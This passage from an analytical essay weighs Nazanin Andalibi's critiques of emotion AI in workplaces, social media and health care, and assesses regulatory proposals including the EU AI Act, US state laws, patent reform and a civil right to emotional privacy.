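Andalibi returned to these arguments in her 2026 interview with Digital Futures in Stockholm. She said her recurring concerns are doubtful validity, techno-solutionism, surveillance and power, and heavier emotional labor, and that they depend on what a tool does, how it is used and on whom. She also said emotion AI "can" obscure root causes and worsen the problems its proponents want to solve. That wording is more cautious than the "often" in the essay's summary box and fits her evidence much better.

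She also said that emotion AI involves "shifting interpretive authority from individuals to institutions." If an employee tells her manager she isn't upset, the manager would normally give her answer some weight, even while doubting it. Once software has labeled her upset, the manager has a reason to disregard her answer. Some of the marketing that Roemmich, Rosenberg and colleagues collected encourages this. Equalture told employers that personality is "one of the easiest things to fake," and Jabri invited them to use its video interviews to discover a candidate's character.

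This shift can happen even if the software is accurate. It might then be larger, because employers would have better grounds for believing the software over the employee.

Managers have always interpreted their employees' moods, and people sometimes misjudge their own, but an employee can argue with a manager's hunch more easily than with a score produced by criteria the employee can't see. Roemmich, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that vendors should at least show candidates the inferences and let them correct mistakes, though they would rather see regulation limit the technology. Corrections would return some authority to candidates, but if employers accepted all of them, they might as well ask candidates how they feel instead.

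### Picard's case for limited uses

Rosalind Picard, who founded the field, shares some of these doubts but still thinks the technology can be worthwhile. She told Tech Monitor that she aimed to automate how people look at a face and guess how someone is reacting. She thinks inferring an inner feeling from those signals goes too far. If she sees a listener nod, she may conclude that he is trying to look attentive, but not that he is happy with what she said.

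Picard co-founded Affectiva in 2009 and left it in 2013. Companies including Coca-Cola and Kellogg's have used its software to look for outward signs that viewers found a commercial funny or interesting, and compared those signs with what the viewers reported. This is very different from scoring a job candidate, because the viewers' own accounts served as a check on the software and no viewer's job depended on their expression.

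Andalibi wants the law to require fully informed consent, ban emotion recognition in some circumstances and protect it in others, such as when it helps autistic people interpret basic emotions. Her model is US law on lie detectors, which restricts their use because their effectiveness depends so much on context.

Safety uses are probably the best counterexample to Andalibi's claim. Tech Monitor mentions facial analysis that spots drivers about to fall asleep. Drowsiness is easier to check than resentment or enthusiasm, and a timely warning could prevent a crash. The alarm doesn't fix a schedule that leaves drivers exhausted, so part of the criticism of techno-solutionism still applies. But a company can fix the schedule and keep the alarm. It would make the exhaustion worse if it used the alarm to justify longer shifts.

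Andalibi says little about such uses in her essay, except that the European Union's workplace ban exempts medical and safety settings. She acknowledges that some survey participants saw benefits but says they also had serious concerns.

Os Keyes, a technology ethics researcher at the University of Washington, gave Tech Monitor a reason to doubt that emotion recognition is safe even as a small part of a larger system. If the system requires a score of 65% and everything else about a person adds up to 64%, a small contribution from a misread expression can change the outcome.

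Limits may also be hard to maintain once a product is on sale. Picard says she was clear with Affectiva's clients about how little audience reactions could reveal. By 2022, the company was claiming on its website that it could detect "nuanced human emotions" and "complex cognitive states."

Picard's conditions would rule out much of what vendors sell to employers. An employee who could lose her job by refusing isn't free to consent, and Andalibi writes that it is still unclear how people could give meaningful consent to emotion AI. Picard doesn't list the uses she would ban, but a compulsory mood score seems unlikely to meet her standard.

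### Failures that are hard to see

In the same article, Tech Monitor paraphrases Andalibi as saying that reform may not be possible until the public, and not just academics, believes the technology is failing. Its failures are often invisible, both to the people whose emotions a system reads and to the people using it.

In hiring, for example, a rejected candidate may never learn that a reading counted against her. The employer sees how well the people it hired perform, but not how the people it rejected would have done. So a system that turned away excellent candidates for not smiling could look successful if the ones who smiled were competent. To discover the mistake, the employer would have to hire some low scorers or let someone test the system, and Andalibi said that auditing "remains very difficult."

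The University of Michigan School of Information stated Andalibi's position more bluntly when it publicized the article in July 2022. Its notice says that reform "won't come until there is a public outcry" and that emotion recognition "doesn't work." It also says the technology is failing both the people it analyzes and the people who use it, whereas in the article she says its failures are invisible to both.

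The public can lose faith in a product without an outcry, and a convincing audit might be enough. "Doesn't work" is the more misleading change because it reduces her argument to a complaint about accuracy. Even if the call center's stress detector read every agent correctly, she could still object that the center had too few agents.

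## Should the law protect data about feelings?

Much of Andalibi's argument about the workplace rests on the power employers have over their staff. A social media company can't fire its users, but it chooses what they see and can use years of their posts, likes and photos to guess how they feel. In one of her early studies of emotion AI, which was about social media, Andalibi argued for special protection for emotion data, and she still supports it.

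### What social media users feared

For *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media* (2020), Andalibi and Buss interviewed 13 US adults for an average of 106 minutes each. They chose people who had posted about both good and bad experiences in the past year, such as a new job or a breakup. They asked participants to imagine that the platform had used their data to infer how they felt.

Most of the 13 people disliked the idea. One compared emotional data to a therapist's notes. Another said that secret emotion detection would be like having a camera in her house. One woman would let a platform infer her current feelings but not predict her future ones. Some objected to the inference itself, whatever its purpose.

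The inference alone didn't particularly bother a 58-year-old woman with depression, but she would mind a lot if someone with direct power over her acted on it. She also feared a feedback loop in which the platform detects that she is depressed and drawn to depressing articles, then shows her more of them.

Andalibi used a similar example when Kate Kaye of the World Privacy Forum interviewed her for its podcast in June 2024. According to the University of Michigan School of Information, she asked what might follow if a platform "knows, or thinks it knows," that someone has depression. She said the person might see advertisements for products or services that may be unhelpful. A user whom the platform wrongly labels depressed could get the same advertisements.

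Neither example is evidence that platforms do this. A law about emotion data might also fail to prevent it, because a feed that shows people more of what they linger on could keep a depressed user reading depressing articles without labeling her depressed. To stop that, a law would have to regulate what feeds promote, whether or not the platform has inferred a feeling.

The interviews are better at showing why people object than how many do. Only one of the 13 participants was a man, and all posted at least weekly. Four were not entirely uncomfortable with emotion recognition. The woman who mentioned cameras also said it didn't really bother her, because she posts nothing very controversial, although finding out about it later would upset her. Many said they would post less, post more vaguely or quit if they knew about it, which Andalibi and Buss treat as a sign of what people value rather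 than a prediction of what they would do.

### If the law covers only faces and voices

In 2022, the technology site Protocol quoted Andalibi in an article headlined "Why emotion AI sets off warning bells, but sentiment analysis does not." Her concern was broader than the headline suggests. In the quote, which the University of Michigan School of Information reproduced that May, she worried that focusing on problems with face or voice data would let companies and regulators "simply shift to other sensitive data types" without addressing the harm, which could persist even if the systems were accurate and unbiased. For example, a call center could stop analyzing its agents' voices and start scoring their chat messages.

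She made the same point to regulators on November 1, 2022, at the annual privacy workshop of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The transcript in the FTC's *PrivacyCon 2022* (2022) shows that she presented her group's studies of patents and workers' attitudes, called emotion data sensitive, and asked regulators to protect workers and scrutinize patents more closely. She also reminded designers that they could choose not to build emotion AI.

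The patent applications suggest that companies could track emotions without facial data. Inventors planned to use text, speech, body signals, physical activity and how people use their computers. Andalibi told the workshop that applicants may claim so many kinds of data just to block competitors or to conceal their real purpose.

Sentiment analysis, software that rates text as positive or negative, can be emotion AI depending on how it is used. It can seem harmless when applied to product reviews. "The zipper broke after a week" is negative about a jacket but reveals little about the reviewer's mood, so a shop that counts such reviews isn't reading anyone's feelings. If an employer runs the same software on one employee's messages every day and concludes that she is becoming unhappy, the employer is using it as emotion AI, although neither the software nor the kind of data has changed.

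Zoom's sales software shows how hard it can be to separate data about feelings from other data. According to TechTarget's *Privacy groups urge Zoom to abandon emotion AI research*, the software analyzed transcripts of video calls and used data such as the number of questions a customer asked to judge whether the customer was engaged. It didn't need facial expressions or tone of voice, but engagement is still a state of mind. Caitlin Seeley George of the campaign group Fight for the Future called even this tool troublesome.

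Inferring emotion from text has problems with validity and bias too. An interviewee in NYU Steinhardt's *Alexa, Am I Happy?* discusses Moxie, a toy robot whose software considers children's choice of words as well as their faces. Such software may treat "friend" as a positive word, so it could misread a child who says that her friend hit her. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* tests emotion models on African American Vernacular English and General American English, drawing on 2.7 million tweets from Los Angeles. As its title suggests, such models can reinforce a stereotype of Black people as angry.

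A rule that exempts text leaves out a lot of emotion AI. A better test is whether the software describes a document or a person. This distinction can also be unclear, because when an employer attaches a sentiment score to a named author, managers may read it as a fact about her.

### What the EU and the US prohibit

The European Union's AI Act prohibits companies from selling or using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and this ban applied from February 2, 2025. In her Interactions essay, Andalibi gives the earlier date for the ban, but the error doesn't damage her argument because the ban was already in effect when the essay appeared in March.

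The ban is narrower than it sounds. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes the face and voice. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines apply the same limit to the workplace ban, so it doesn't cover software that scores only the wording of an employee's emails. In Protocol, Andalibi warned about a very similar gap. The Act also doesn't count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions, so an employer can use an alarm for drowsy drivers.

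Outside work and education, the Act generally classifies biometric emotion recognition as high-risk instead of prohibiting it. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for these high-risk systems to December 2, 2027.

The United States has no comparable federal ban as of December 2026, though some state laws cover parts of the problem. Illinois requires employers to get job applicants' consent before using AI to analyze their video interviews, and it separately requires companies to get consent before collecting face scans or voiceprints. But Tech Brew warns that in much of the country, employers might not have to tell workers about emotion AI.

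The FTC can also act against companies that deceive their customers. At the 2022 workshop, its chief technologist, Stephanie Nguyen, said her team helped the agency's lawyers identify when hiring software that advertised emotion recognition was "pseudoscience." Such action could stop a vendor from making false claims about accuracy, but it would do much less to stop an accurate system from invading workers' privacy.

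### Treating emotion data as sensitive

Privacy laws often give extra protection to sensitive data, such as health records, by requiring companies to get explicit consent before using it. Andalibi wants US law to treat emotion data this way, mainly because people in the social media interviews described their emotions as more intimate than other data and easier to manipulate them with.

Her definition covers both a person who writes "I am sad" and one who likes posts about depression. Covering only direct statements would leave a serious gap, because emotion AI exists to infer what people haven't said.

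Data about feelings is hard to protect by law because almost anything can reveal a feeling. Andalibi and Buss define emotional data as data from which emotional states can be inferred, such as a black-and-white picture someone took while sad. By that definition, a playlist and a late-night ice cream order are also emotional data. If companies needed special consent for all of it, people would face so many requests that they would probably click "agree" without reading them.

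A narrower law could apply only when a company infers a feeling, or uses or sells the inference. The law would not apply to a picture until software labeled the photographer sad. It would still cover Andalibi's example of a platform that infers depression, which seems to be the kind of case she cares about most.

She also wants the protection to apply even when nobody can identify the person, which is harder to defend. Andalibi and Buss cite a UK survey by Andrew McStay in which 50.6% of people were uncomfortable with emotion recognition, but 30.6% would accept it if the data were anonymous and another 8.2% would accept it even if the inferences were linked to them. They caution that attitudes in the US may differ. They also cite research in which people were more comfortable with researchers using Twitter to monitor depression across a group than to assess individuals. Strict consent rules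 for anonymous data could make that kind of research difficult, even though many people don't mind emotion recognition when the data is anonymous.

Anonymous data can still do harm. If a manager learns that a team of four is resentful, leaving out their names won't protect them much. One of the social media users also thought that anyone who knew how a population felt could control people better by choosing what information they received. These are good reasons to restrict manipulation and reports on small groups, but they don't show that a city's average mood needs the same protection as a medical record.

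Most general state privacy laws in the US exempt data about employees, with California the main exception. Adding emotion data to the sensitive categories in those laws would therefore help social media users much more than the call center agents and job applicants in Andalibi's workplace research.

### Privacy over feelings as a civil right

Andalibi's second proposal is to make privacy over our feelings a civil right. She takes the idea from the law professor Danielle Citron, who argues for a civil right to intimate privacy, which covers our identities, bodies, health and relationships.

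The proposal addresses the weakness of consent as a protection. Andalibi told Digital Futures that emotion AI often monitors intimate parts of life without meaningful consent, and a consent rule does little to protect employees who can't safely refuse. A civil right could be stronger if workers couldn't waive it. US workers generally can't sign away their protection from future racial discrimination, and the law could treat emotional privacy the same way.

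But people read one another's feelings all the time, and few would want a right against a colleague noticing that they look upset. The right would have to apply only to software, and even then it could conflict with uses that many people support. Andalibi and Buss mention technology that helps autistic people communicate. If an autistic man uses such a tool to learn that the woman he is talking to seems annoyed, it helps him by analyzing her, perhaps without her consent.

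The essay doesn't explain how the right would apply in such a case, whether people could waive it for a mood-tracking app they like, or who could sue. These details would largely determine the right's practical effect. A right that only barred employers, schools and insurers from using software to infer people's feelings would be much easier to defend than a general one, because those institutions can punish people who refuse.

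### Health care and other settings

Andalibi calls the EU's attention to emotion AI "well justified and commendable" but thinks its law leaves people unprotected in some high-stakes settings. Her main example is health care, where she fears patients will lose influence over decisions about their treatment. Suppose a patient tells her doctor that a new drug has helped, but software labels her depressed. If the doctor trusts the software and raises the dose, the patient has lost some influence over her treatment, even if the software was right about her mood.

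She isn't entirely fair to the EU here, since the Act covers biometric emotion recognition in other settings through its high-risk category. But the duties for that category have been postponed, which makes her complaint stronger in late 2026.

The bigger problem with copying the workplace ban is that patients and doctors usually want the same thing. A doctor would normally use a reading to treat the patient, while an employer may use one to get rid of an employee. A ban would also remove any benefit for patients who have trouble describing how they feel. Andalibi asks regulators to "consider" these other settings and doesn't spell out a ban for health care, which leaves room for milder rules. The law could require doctors to tell patients about a reading and let them refuse the analysis without losing care. These rules would address her worry about influence more directly than an accuracy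 requirement.

### Evidence from patent applicants

The US Patent and Trademark Office grants a patent if an invention is new, useful and not obvious. Andalibi wants it to ask more about usefulness by requiring applicants to provide evidence of how they evaluated the technology, in which populations, and with what results. She also wants the office to regulate these audits and request them before deployment, as the Food and Drug Administration does.

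Her reason is that "useful" doesn't specify who benefits. At the FTC workshop, she said that most of the benefits described in the workplace patents were for employers, and that it was unclear whether workers would welcome the ones meant for them. She also objected that the patents treated workers' ordinary efforts to keep their feelings private as deception for the technology to overcome.

Patent examiners can already reject an invention, such as a perpetual motion machine, if its claimed use isn't credible. Scientists dispute whether emotions can be read from faces, so an examiner could reasonably ask an applicant for evidence that such a system works.

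But a patent is the wrong tool for controlling deployment. It gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, and a company doesn't need one to sell a product. If the patent office rejected a system that scores workers' moods, the inventor could sell it anyway, and so could every competitor. The comparison with the Food and Drug Administration fails because companies can't legally market a new drug without that agency's approval. Inventors also often apply for patents before they have a product to test.

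If Andalibi wants testing before deployment, a regulator with power over sales or use would be far more effective. That regulator could still use patent applications as an early warning of what companies hope to build.

### How far discomfort supports regulation

Andalibi's broadest evidence of public opinion is a survey of nearly 600 people in the US, which she led and presented in 2025. According to the University of Michigan School of Information, it covered 11 settings: work, job interviews, education, health care, cars, border control, public spaces, social media, consumer research, toys for children and personal pursuits. Comfort was low in all of them. It was highest in health care and especially low in social media, job interviews and consumer research. People were somewhat more comfortable with AI detecting happiness and surprise than detecting other emotions.

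The announcement gives no percentages or average scores, so it doesn't show how large these differences were. It also seems to contradict itself about race. It first reports that marginalized groups, "such as minorities and individuals with disabilities," were significantly less comfortable, but later says that people of color were generally more comfortable than white people, except in settings like public spaces and job interviews.

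The most likely explanation is that "minorities" lumps together groups with different views. A related study that Andalibi co-authored offers indirect support, since it covered attitudes to AI in general rather than emotion AI. University of Michigan School of Information's *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively* reports that the researchers surveyed over 700 people and deliberately included extra trans, nonbinary, disabled and racial minority participants, but the headline finding leaves out racial minorities. If the more specific of the two statements is right, the 2025 survey does not show that people of color are less comfortable with emotion AI in general.

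In response to the results, Andalibi called for regulation of emotion AI and emotion data in the US. People's discomfort is a good reason to take that call seriously. Surveillance is bad partly because people don't want it, so their objections count even if nobody can point to a lost job or a misdiagnosis.

People's discomfort is a poor guide to which uses the law should restrict. They were most comfortable with health care uses, but health care is also the main setting where Andalibi wants to extend protection, so her argument there has to depend on what could happen to patients. People might also feel at ease with a toy that collects their child's emotions because they haven't thought about where the data goes.

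The source of people's discomfort also matters. If they mainly dislike secrecy, the law could require companies to tell them about the tracking, but disclosure won't satisfy people who dislike the inference itself. To help distinguish these objections, one could use a study by Roemmich and Andalibi, who varied the kind of data and the purpose in scenarios about work and health care but had participants assume confidentiality and consent throughout. Any discomfort that remained would be hard to attribute to secrecy.

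Familiarity could change people's minds as well. According to Georgia Tech, most people don't know that emotion AI exists, so many survey participants may be reacting to something they have just heard of. Andalibi and Buss acknowledge that people may get used to a new technology, but they think the technology is easier to change while it is still new. In 2025, the Georgia Tech researcher Noura Howell and two doctoral students held workshops across Atlanta in which people tried emotion AI before sharing their concerns and ideas. Opinions formed this way would be a better basis for legislation than first reactions, particularly if researchers asked people which uses they would forbid and which they would want to control themselves.
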